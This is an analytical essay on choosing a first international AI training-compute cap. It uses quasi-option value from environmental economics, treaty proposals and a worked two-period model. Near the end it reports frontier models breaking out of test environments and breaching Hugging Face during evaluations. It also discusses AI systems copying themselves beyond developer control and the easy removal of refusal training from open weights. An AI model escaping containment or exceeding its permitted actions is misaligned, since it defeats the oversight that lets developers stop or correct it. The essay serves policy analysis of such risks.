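# Irreversibility and quasi-option value in choosing an initial AI compute cap

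## What a training-compute cap is and why its first level matters

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train one AI model. Training runs below the cap are allowed, though they may require supervision. Since 2023, several researchers and campaigners have drafted international agreements based on such a cap. They fear that developers will build a system that could cause a catastrophe or escape human control, and they propose limiting computation because governments can measure it.

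Every agreement to cap training compute needs an initial cap. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, though the parties can change the cap once they know more. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when one choice is irreversible and more information will arrive before the next decision, the choice that keeps both options open has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. This result seems to favour a low initial cap, but whether it does depends on facts about AI and treaties.

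### What a cap counts

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that AI chips use. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the FLOP that go into a model to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much.

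An Nvidia H100, a common AI training chip, performs 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years.

A cap also needs a definition of a training run. The most detailed one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's full draft treaty, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. This includes pre-training, the first big run on general data, and post-training,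 the later runs that refine the model. The definition is deliberately broad, which is sensible because a developer could otherwise stop just under the cap and continue training under another name. Using a finished model, or writing better instructions for it, does not count as training.

The rules for counting operations are not fully settled. Scher and colleagues count operations at 16-bit precision or in the format actually used, whichever total is higher, while an earlier treaty draft counts 32-bit operations. A cap of 10^24 operations is therefore not quite the same limit in both.

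### Why compute, when capability is the worry

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that the limit would ideally be on capabilities rather than compute. But developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and by then any dangerous model already exists. They can estimate training compute before the run begins, so they know in advance whether a plan is legal and are unlikely to break the rule by accident. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in that treaty to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, using yield as a proxy for a hazard that was harder to specify.

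Outsiders can also check compute, at least in principle, because large runs need thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can find and watch. How well this works depends on the level of the cap. At full speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about twelve days, while a run of 10^27 would take 100,000 of them nearly four months. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably spot a facility of about 10,000 H100s because its cooling equipment is conspicuous. The rooftop equipment of a 1,000-chip facility looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to spot smaller facilities, but a low cap would still be harder to police.

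According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European Union, the United States and Britain still have no independent technical means of verifying the training compute that developers report. Engineers could in theory build limits into chips so that a training run halts when it reaches its quota. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes this idea and its main weakness, which is that a developer might split one large run into many small ones.

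The larger objection is that compute tracks capability only roughly. Better data or algorithms can make a model more capable than one trained with more compute, and algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given ability every year. Compute used in post-training or while a model is answering also adds ability, and researchers understand its effects less well than those of pre-training compute. MIRI concedes all of this but argues that a rough measure available beforehand is more useful than an exact one that arrives too late. That seems right for a ban on creating something.

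A cap forbids training a model with more than a set amount of compute, whereas the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the since-revoked US executive order of 2023 only require developers who cross them to report on or test the model.

### The numbers proposed so far

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was an early proposal to write a specific cap into a treaty. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed banning the development, possession and use of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold". Above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safety rules. As written, the ban would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year. Miotti called both numbers imperfect proxies and expected the parties to lower them as training methods improved.

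The MIRI draft of November 2025 keeps the figure of 10^24 and builds more around it:

- Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal, apart from exceptions that the treaty's technical body may grant, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.
- Post-training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal. This limit applies to models that existed before the agreement. People could go on using those, but could not greatly improve them.
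- From 10^22 FLOP upwards a developer must report the run in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Below 10^22 FLOP anyone may train freely.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they expect models below it to be harmless with 2025 algorithms and wanted a margin for better algorithms later. MIRI estimates that a run that size costs about a million dollars. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 is high enough that a hobbyist would not cross it by mistake.

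Other authors have proposed very different ceilings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or their verification and found a numerical ceiling in four of them. The table lists those four alongside Miotti's first draft.

| Proposal | Training illegal above | Licence, monitoring or safety rules from |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
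| Scher and colleagues, for MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. Miotti backed the lowest and expected it to be revised downwards, but two years later he co-wrote the plan that set the ban at the highest. The people proposing these ceilings broadly agree about the danger, so the spread is a fair measure of how little anyone can say about where it starts.

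### Where existing models stand

Scher and colleagues cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, about 4 × 10^24 for its successor DeepSeek-R1, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. All three were near but not at the frontier in mid-2025, and MIRI's cap would have made it illegal to train them. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by then. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that about 30 models had passed 10^25 as of 2025, starting with GPT-4.

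Training compute is hardest to estimate for the largest models because their developers publish little, and there are no good estimates for the closed models of 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used just above 10^25, so seven doublings would put the largest runs of autumn 2026 somewhat above 10^27. This extrapolation could be off by a large factor. If it is anywhere near right, a cap of 10^27 would be close to the current frontier, and MIRI's cap would be about a thousand times below it.

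### What governments had done by the end of November 2026

No state or treaty body is known to have adopted a training-compute cap. The closest thing to one is an American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on "advanced AI". Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* reports that this term covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that could be adjusted yearly. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system except to remove dangerous abilities or disable it. The pause would in effect be a national cap with no fixed end date, lasting until a new federal department was running. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill also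 calls for international agreements against superintelligence. The bill was still in committee in November, and Sanders has said he will revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

Its prospects under the present administration look poor. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was behind the proposal, conceded that the two countries might never agree on a limit they could verify.

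AI companies' own proposals mostly avoid a FLOP ceiling. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He named no initial level (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, includes safety thresholds and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor. He still opposes a pause. In August the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* limiting the share of its computers that a company may use to improve its models. For example, at least 70% would serve outside customers and 25% would go to published safety research.

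With these other measures, someone would still have to choose the initial perplexity limit or percentage on the same limited evidence.

### Starting low and starting high

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin. They write that a cap set too low would forgo a great deal of value and one set too high would be very dangerous, but that "nobody knows" how high is too high.

Scaling laws are the best forecasting tool available. They let a company use small experiments to predict how much a bigger training run will reduce a model's prediction error. But no one can reliably infer from that error what the model will be able to do, such as whether it could run an AI laboratory unaided. Scaling laws also hold algorithms and data fixed, and both are improving quickly. MIRI accordingly describes its own cap of 10^24 as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence within that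 limit using the methods that exist when the agreement begins.

It argues for risking a cap that is too low by comparing the choice to driving in fog. A driver who knows there is a cliff ahead, but has almost no idea how far, should brake hard. The analogy assumes that the driver loses little by stopping and that the fog may lift while the car stands still. Either assumption could fail for AI, because stopping might mean giving up a lot, and training larger models might be the only way to find out where the danger lies.

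**Starting low** means setting the first cap well below the compute of the largest existing models and planning to raise it as evidence of safety comes in. MIRI's draft does this, as do the proposals at 10^25, though less drastically. **Starting high** means setting the first cap near or above the compute of the largest existing models and planning to lower it if evidence of danger appears. The ceilings of 10^27 are the closest examples. If danger begins at 10^26, a cap of 10^27 would let developers legally build dangerous models before anyone had reason to lower it. If danger begins at 10^30, a cap of 10^24 would block many useful models for as long as it lasted and prevent no catastrophe.

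The case for starting low rests on four conditions.

- Capabilities that have spread must be impossible to recall, or nearly so. If governments could withdraw a dangerous model the way a carmaker withdraws a faulty car, a high start would be a cheap mistake.
- People must be able to learn about the danger while the cap is low. If only larger training runs reveal it, a low cap preserves the ignorance that justified it.
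- A low start must lose little for good. Benefits that arrive late are a smaller loss than benefits that never arrive, or than a treaty that collapses because its members found it too strict.
- The cap must later move in response to evidence. A low number that politics has frozen in place amounts to a permanent ban, and a high one that nobody can bring down gives no protection once the danger is known.

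## The Arrow–Fisher–Henry argument applied to a first cap

The argument for keeping options open was first made about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied projects whose environmental costs nobody could estimate well. Studies of pollution damage at the time mostly treated uncertain costs as certain, and Arrow and Fisher asked whether this led governments to permit too much.

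### The land problem

Suppose a planner must decide whether to preserve a tract of wild land or develop it. There are two periods, now and later. She knows what development would earn now, but not what the wild land will be worth later, perhaps because nobody has studied its plants. Development is permanent, but if she preserves the land now, she can still develop it later, when she will know more.

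Cost-benefit analysis usually replaces each unknown with its average and picks the course with the higher total. Arrow and Fisher showed that this method is biased towards developing land. A planner who preserves the land can choose again with better information, and the averages leave out the value of that second choice. According to Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, Arrow and Fisher defined quasi-option value as a reduction in the net benefits of development. Henry defined an "irreversibility effect" in much the same way.

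Graham-Tomasi also interprets quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development. With this tax, a planner who ignores the chance of learning would still make the right decision. In the simplest case, the tax equals the probability that preservation turns out to be the better use, multiplied by what she would then lose by being unable to undo the development.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, put rough numbers on a partly hypothetical case. Searchers had found a wild perennial relative of maize in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and breeders hoped to develop a perennial crop from it. Clearing the land before the discovery would have destroyed the plant. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preservation would pay off. The average future benefit was $0.76 billion for preservation and $3.11 billion for development. Even so, being able to learn whether preservation would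 pay off before choosing was worth $0.33 billion. Clearing the land at once therefore made sense only if it earned at least $0.33 billion more in the first period than preserving it. An analyst working with averages would have cleared it for any first-period gain.

Developing the land can still be justified. In *Quasi-Option Value*, an earlier paper, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote Arrow and Fisher's caution that an irreversible action may still be the right one. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, and the planner then weighs those benefits against the costs as usual.

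### Fisher's derivation

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the proof to a few lines. Let 0 stand for preserved land and 1 for developed land. B1(0) and B1(1) are their first-period benefits, which the planner knows. B2(0) and B2(1) are their second-period benefits, which she does not know yet. E[ ] is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

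If she preserves the land now and will learn the second-period benefits before she chooses again, she can expect

B1(0) + E[max{B2(0), B2(1)}]

because she will pick whichever use proves better. If she preserves the land now but will learn nothing, she has to choose by the averages, and can expect only

B1(0) + max{E[B2(0)], E[B2(1)]}

If she develops now, she can expect B1(1) + E[B2(1)] whether or not she learns anything, since she has no choice left to make. Learning therefore changes the value of preserving and leaves the value of developing alone. The change is the quasi-option value:

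E[max{B2(0), B2(1)}] − max{E[B2(0)], E[B2(1)]}

Quasi-option value is the average of the best outcomes minus the best of the average outcomes. It can never be negative. Fisher proves this with Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, and taking a maximum is a convex function. More simply, a planner can always ignore what she learns and do what she would have done anyway, so the prospect of learning cannot make her worse off on average.

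A small example shows how quasi-option value can reverse a decision. Say developed land will be worth 4 later, while preserved land will be worth 10 or 0 with equal chances. A planner who will learn nothing does best to keep the land wild, which averages 5. A planner who will learn the preserved land's worth before choosing can keep it wild if it is worth 10 and develop it for 4 if it is worth 0, which averages 7. The quasi-option value is the difference, 2. Now suppose developing today brings an extra 1.5 in the first period. A planner who expects to learn nothing then develops today, since 5.5 beats 5, but one who expects to learn waits, since 7 beats 5.5.

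### What the value measures

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, connected this result to decision theorists' existing concept of the value of information, the most a decision-maker should pay to find something out before choosing. Quasi-option value is a special form of it, the value of the information to someone who has already decided to preserve. Someone who develops at once gets nothing from the same information.

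The condition matters because, as Fisher and Hanemann explain, quasi-option value can be larger than the planner's gain from being able to learn. If developing at once is best even when she can learn, the information is worth nothing to her, yet quasi-option value may still be positive. If learning changes her decision from developing to preserving, she gains something, but less than the quasi-option value, because she gives up developing, which was better on expected values alone.

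The result does not depend on risk aversion, a dislike of gambles. Fisher's planner cares only about the average outcome, and she waits because she will choose better later. The argument should therefore apply to a compute cap even if the government is willing to gamble, provided that learning is likely enough and the harm is permanent. Environmental economists had earlier used "option value" for something that depends on attitudes to risk and can be positive or negative, so Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish their concept.

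### The same choice for a cap

Governments negotiating a first cap face a similar problem. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) notes that Arrow and Fisher thought the idea could apply outside environmental economics to any decision affected by uncertainty, information and irreversibility. Nobody appears to have published a calculation of the quasi-option value of a training-compute cap. The model below, which has no published source, adapts Fisher's land problem by replacing the land with a cap.

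The parties choose between a low cap and a high one, for instance 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, without knowing whether training at scales between the two is dangerous. Four quantities describe the possible outcomes, and a fifth describes learning:

- p is the probability that training between the two caps is dangerous.
- D is the loss if it is dangerous and the parties allow it. The loss is permanent.
- b1 is the benefit in the first period of allowing it, if it is safe.
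- b2 is the benefit in all later periods of allowing it, if it is safe.
- q is the probability that the parties learn the truth while the low cap holds.

Every benefit and loss is relative to keeping the low cap for ever, which therefore counts as zero. If the parties start high, they get both benefits when the range is safe and suffer the loss when it is not. On average, starting high is worth

(1 − p)(b1 + b2) − pD

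If they start low, they give up b1 and choose again later. With probability q, they will know by then whether the range is safe and will raise the cap only if it is, which is worth (1 − p)b2 on average. With probability 1 − q, they will have learned nothing and will choose the better of two options: raising the cap anyway, which is worth (1 − p)b2 − pD, or keeping it low, which is worth zero.

The quasi-option value is the difference that the prospect of learning makes to starting low:

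q × min{(1 − p)b2, pD}

The smaller of the two amounts appears because learning corrects only the mistake the parties would have made without it. If they would have raised the cap, learning stops them from doing so when it is dangerous, which is worth pD. If they would have kept it low, learning lets them collect benefits they would have missed, which is worth (1 − p)b2.

When (1 − p)b2 is larger than pD, so that the parties would raise the cap later even if they learned nothing, the comparison between starting low and starting high becomes very simple. Most of the terms cancel, and starting low is better if

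qpD > (1 − p)b1

The left side is the expected harm that learning would prevent. The right side is the expected benefit lost by waiting.

### An example with numbers

This illustrative example uses p = 0.1, D = 100, b1 = 5 and b2 = 20, in arbitrary units. Nobody has estimated these values for a real treaty. They describe a range that is probably safe, but where the possible loss is four times the total possible benefit.

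| Course | Outcome if dangerous (probability 0.1) | Outcome if safe (probability 0.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start high | −100 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Start low, learn nothing, raise the cap anyway | −100 | 20 | 8 |
| Start low, learn the truth, raise the cap only if safe | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Keep the low cap for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the parties are certain to learn nothing, starting low is worth 8 and starting high is worth 12.5, so they should start high. By waiting, they would lose the first-period benefit, 4.5 on average, and then take the same gamble they could have taken immediately.

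Now suppose there is an even chance of learning the truth, so q = 0.5. Starting low is worth halfway between 8 and 18, which is 13. The quasi-option value is 5, just enough to make the low cap the better start. If q is below the break-even value of 0.45, the parties should start high.

At q = 0.5, starting low is only slightly better. If b1 were 6 instead of 5, starting high would be worth 13.4 and would again be the better choice. The length of the first period also matters, because a longer one gives researchers more time to find out the truth but delays more benefits. A negotiator who wants the low cap to be worth the delay should therefore consider how quickly evidence can arrive, as well as how much.

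The size of the possible loss makes a bigger difference than anything else. The next table keeps the other numbers and changes only D.

| Loss if dangerous (D) | Start high | Start low, no learning | Start low, q = 0.5 | Quasi-option value at q = 0.5 | q needed for a low start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18.5 | 14 | 16 | 2 | none is high enough |
| 100 | 12.5 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.14 |
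| 1,000 | −77.5 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The chance of learning the truth later affects the choice of first cap only if D is between 45 and 225. Below 45, the parties should start high even if they are sure to learn the truth, and above 225 they should start low even if they are sure to learn nothing.

The quasi-option value also stops growing once D is large. It is 9 both when D is 200 and when D is 1,000. At these values, the parties would never raise the cap without knowing whether the higher range is safe, so learning no longer prevents that mistake. It only lets them gain the benefits of the higher range if that range turns out to be safe, and those benefits do not depend on D.

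Someone who thinks the loss could be human extinction does not need quasi-option value to justify a low cap, because ordinary expected values already favour one by a wide margin. With p at only 0.01, starting low has the higher expected value even with no prospect of learning once D exceeds 2,475, about a hundred times the benefits. For such a person, the prospect of learning is mainly a reason to think the cap need not be permanent. Quasi-option value matters most to people who think the danger is serious but that, on present evidence, larger models are worth the risk.

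The model treats harm as permanent, though some may be partly reversible, which would lower D. It also assumes that the parties can learn without training larger models, and that they must choose between two caps when they could choose any cap in between.

### The Dixit–Pindyck version

Economists who study business investment have their own version of the argument, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in a 1994 book. In Fisher's summary, a firm is deciding whether to build a factory whose cost it cannot recover, and the price of its product may rise or fall next year. If the firm waits a year, it can see what happens and build only if the price has risen. Dixit and Pindyck measure the value of being able to wait, which they compare to holding a call option, the right but not the obligation to buy a share at a fixed price.

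Fisher argues that the two values are formally equivalent. When he puts the benefits of land into the Dixit–Pindyck formula, he gets the same expression as before, the average of the maximum minus the maximum of the averages. He wanted to let environmental economists borrow from the much larger literature on investment.

However, the equivalence holds only in special cases. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), a version of which was published in a journal as *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014), credits Mensink and Requate (2005) with showing that the two values differ and gives the exact relation between them. Quasi-option value compares waiting with learning to waiting without learning, while the Dixit–Pindyck value compares the best plan when one may wait and learn with the best plan when one must act now or never.

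Traeger connects them through what he calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to go ahead later even if no news arrives. By his rule, a decision-maker should act now only if the net present value of acting, compared with never acting, exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value.

In the cap example with q = 0.5, the net present value of starting high is 12.5. The simple option value, which comes from being able to raise the cap later even without learning anything, is 8. The quasi-option value is 5. These two values add up to 13, which is more than 12.5, so the parties should start low. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the difference between 13 and 12.5, or 0.5.

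Starting low only delays the high cap. Comparing the quasi-option value of 5 directly with the net present value of 12.5 wrongly favours starting high, because it treats the high cap as given up for ever. Without any prospect of learning, the parties would start high and expect 12.5, whereas with it they start low and expect 13. The prospect of learning is therefore worth 0.5 to them overall, a tenth of the quasi-option value. This difference illustrates Hanemann's point about conditional information.

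The Dixit–Pindyck value is simpler for making the decision, since any positive value means that waiting is better. Traeger thinks the quasi-option value is more useful for understanding what is at stake, because it shows the gain from learning and the loss from delay separately. Negotiators would need that separation, since they are likely to disagree about how much anyone will learn.

### MIRI's argument against pausing later

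The closest argument to this one in the debate over compute caps is informal. Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that governments could wait and pause later, once the danger is clearer. They reply that waiting would risk overshooting the point where danger begins, and they want the halt to come before anyone has trained a dangerous system.

If a system can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control AI use as well as training, which would require much more invasive inspections. If a system can do much of the work of AI research, it could help people find more efficient algorithms, which would offset limits on hardware. Meanwhile, AI chips would keep spreading and become harder to track. Governments might also build large secret facilities, which Scher and colleagues think probably do not exist yet.

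These reasons support the two-period model's assumption that the parties cannot simply start high and correct the mistake afterwards, but they do not all count equally against a high first cap. Scher and colleagues are arguing against having no agreement for now, whereas a treaty with a cap of 10^27 could still register chips and inspect data centres from the day it came into force. That would deal with much of the worry about spreading hardware and secret facilities. The worries about a dangerous system that already exists apply in full, because a high cap could allow developers to train one legally.

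The same analysis helps with MIRI's comparison to driving through fog towards a cliff. Braking hard can be right because the fall would be so terrible that no sensible driver would go on without seeing the road, which is a large D in the model. A separate reason to brake is that the fog may be about to lift, so a short stop would lose little time and the driver would learn a lot. This is a large q.

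MIRI mostly relies on the first reason. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. (Their 10% is the chance that AI of any kind causes extinction, whereas p is the chance that one range of computation is dangerous.) With a loss that large, the driver should wait until the fog lifts, even if that means never driving on. A driver who would lose less by going over the edge should wait only if he has some reason to expect better visibility. Because the analogy fits both drivers, it can make an argument for a very long halt look like an argument for a brief stop.

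MIRI's overall position, a precautionary cap that the parties can revise, is still close to Arrow and Fisher's, but MIRI does not quantify the losses from delay or the chance that anyone will learn enough to end the delay.

### Formal models of pausing

Some recent models estimate the value of pausing AI, though they don't address the choice of a first cap. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates the value of delaying AI development by a month at different points in a takeoff, a period of very fast AI progress. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start removes 0.117 from the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe. The benefit is smaller for later pauses and turns negative just before month 16. If developers move their research computers to safety work during the pause, they learn roughly twice as fast, and a month's pause at the start removes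 0.255.

Early months are worth more partly because more risk still lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce, which supports restricting early. The later loss arises because the existing model is already dangerous late in the takeoff, and a pause exposes people to it for longer. This is a difficulty for defenders of a low cap. The two-period model leaves it out by assuming zero risk under the low cap. Since MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, that assumption holds only if those models are safe enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also allows that stronger models may make safety research more productive, which could make a later pause better.

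*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements between a leader in AI and a follower. For a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed, it puts the probability of global catastrophe at 80% if the two race and 6.7% if both comply with a 24-month pause. For a 36-month takeoff, the probabilities are 87% and 26.1%. The probabilities depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and racing is not the same as having a high cap. But for anyone who accepts them, the bottom row of the table above would apply, and the parties should restrict training whether or not they expect to learn.

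*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies option theory to companies' decisions about when to adopt AI. A firm can deploy AI fully at an unrecoverable cost, wait, or pay a smaller sum for a pilot that teaches it something without committing it. A treaty could include something like a pilot by keeping the general cap low and licensing a few supervised runs above it. MIRI's draft leaves room for this by inviting exceptions for safety evaluations. Such a run would be worth allowing only if its risk were small, which is hard to be sure of when the danger comes from training itself.

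*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning from earlier work on investment that not every staged decision is a real option. To have a real option, the holder needs a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a real decision still to make. A low cap that nobody could ever raise would fail the first requirement.

### Counting the value twice, and counting it when nobody will learn

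The most common mistake with quasi-option value is to add it to a calculation that already includes it. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns against treating this value as a separate category of benefit, because it is the gain from making the decision properly. Someone who has already worked out the best plan, including what to do after each possible discovery, does not need to calculate it.

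In the cap example, suppose q is only 0.3. Starting low is worth 8 if the parties ignore the chance to learn and choose again, and 11 if they include it. The difference of 3 is the quasi-option value. Starting high is worth 12.5, so the parties should start high. An adviser who adds the 3 to the 11 counts it twice, gets 14, and wrongly recommends the low cap.

Estimates from real cases also give some reason not to assume that quasi-option value is large. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that quasi-option value did justify preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The estimate was much larger in a small survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, where the compensation people wanted for giving up the chance to learn first was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.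 There are few such estimates, and none concerns anything like AI. Ordinary questions also dominate in the cap example, where whether D is 40 or 1,000 matters far more than whether q is 0.4 or 0.5.

The other mistake is to appeal to quasi-option value simply because nobody knows where the danger begins. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if nothing will reduce that ignorance. In the example, when q is zero, a low start is 4.5 worse than a high one. An advocate of a low cap who cannot say what evidence is likely to arrive, and roughly when, has to argue from the size of the possible loss.

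As Graham-Tomasi observes, the prospect of learning affects a decision only if the planner could learn something that would show it to be wrong. Likewise, if governments would keep the first cap whatever the tests showed, or raise it on a fixed date regardless, the quasi-option value is zero however good the research. So q must be the chance that the parties both learn the truth and act on it. Suppose they have a 60% chance of learning it and a 70% chance of acting on what they learn. If they otherwise do what they would have done in ignorance, the effective q is 0.42, and with the base numbers they should start high.

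## Why capabilities that have spread cannot be recalled

The two-period model treats the loss from a mistaken high cap as permanent, even though the parties can agree to lower the cap if they find they set it too high. A lower cap restricts only future training. It leaves in place the models that developers have already trained and everything people have learned from them.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call a change practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. One of their examples is nuclear weapons, which permanently changed warfare once the world knew how to use them. Whether the spread of a dangerous AI capability would meet this definition depends on how it happens.

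### Five ways a capability can outlive a cut

The clearest case is an open-weight model, since anyone can download its parameters and keep a copy. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty could not undo this. Developers had already published the weights of many models above the treaty's cap, so it lets people use them and bans only large modifications. Enforcing Miotti's proposed ban on possession would have required finding every copy on every private disk.

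A later cut would therefore still prevent major upgrades of a published model and larger successors to it. It would not prevent people from using the model or making small changes to it, and small changes can matter a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. After publication, the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

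Governments could try to control the computers that run such models, but the hardware soon becomes too common. MIRI's draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

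Theft has much the same result, except that nobody else may know about it, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file in place. Weights are also hard to contain. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. After a theft, a lower cap would still stop the thieves from training a better model in any data centre that inspectors can see, but it could not make them delete the one they have. A government that had secretly stolen a powerful model might even welcome a lower cap, because it would stop rivals from building a stronger one.

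Distillation can copy a model's capabilities without access to its weights. Someone puts many questions to a capable model, records the answers, and trains a smaller model to answer in the same way. MIRI's draft treaty counts this as training, so above 10^22 FLOP the developer would have to show the data to inspectors, who might recognise a banned model's answers in it. Below that level, nobody would check the data. A lower cap would not erase answers that people had already recorded, and they could keep collecting new ones because the treaty permits the use of existing models.

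A distilled copy is usually weaker than the original, though. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. A model trained on another's answers may well lack skills that those answers rarely show.

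Methods are even harder to take back, because people remember them. Suppose developers working under a high cap found an improvement as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. If the parties then lowered the cap to 10^24 FLOP, developers could build models that would previously have taken 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. To get the protection that an initial cap of 10^24 would have given, the parties would have to lower it to about 1.4 × 10^23. Researchers might have found the same improvement under a low cap, so only part of this difference is due to starting high.

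A treaty can still limit how people apply a method they know. MIRI's draft would restrict larger runs to approved techniques and have governments interview researchers to check that nobody is working on banned ones. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. These measures would make a known method harder to use at scale but would do little about a small run by someone who had read the paper describing it.

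The last route is loss of control over a running system. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, during an internal test. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* calls it the first reported case of frontier models breaching an outside company during a lab's own evaluation. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment at AISI, but did not try to breach other companies' websites.

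These incidents show that containment can fail, but not that a model can survive its developer's attempts to shut it down. OpenAI was running the models that attacked Hugging Face, so it could still stop them. If a model had copied itself to computers that its developer did not control, lowering the cap might keep it from training a larger successor in a monitored data centre, but would not shut it down. Scher and colleagues think that humanity could not recover from losing control of a sufficiently advanced system. If they are right, lowering the cap after such a loss would be useless, however soon it happened.

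### How much time a cut would have

Theft and loss of control can happen at any moment, but capabilities usually reach open-weight models after a delay that researchers can measure. The most capable models have mostly been closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the developer. Open-weight models of similar ability appear some months later. If a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, governments would have roughly that long to prevent the release of open-weight models that have it.

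Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

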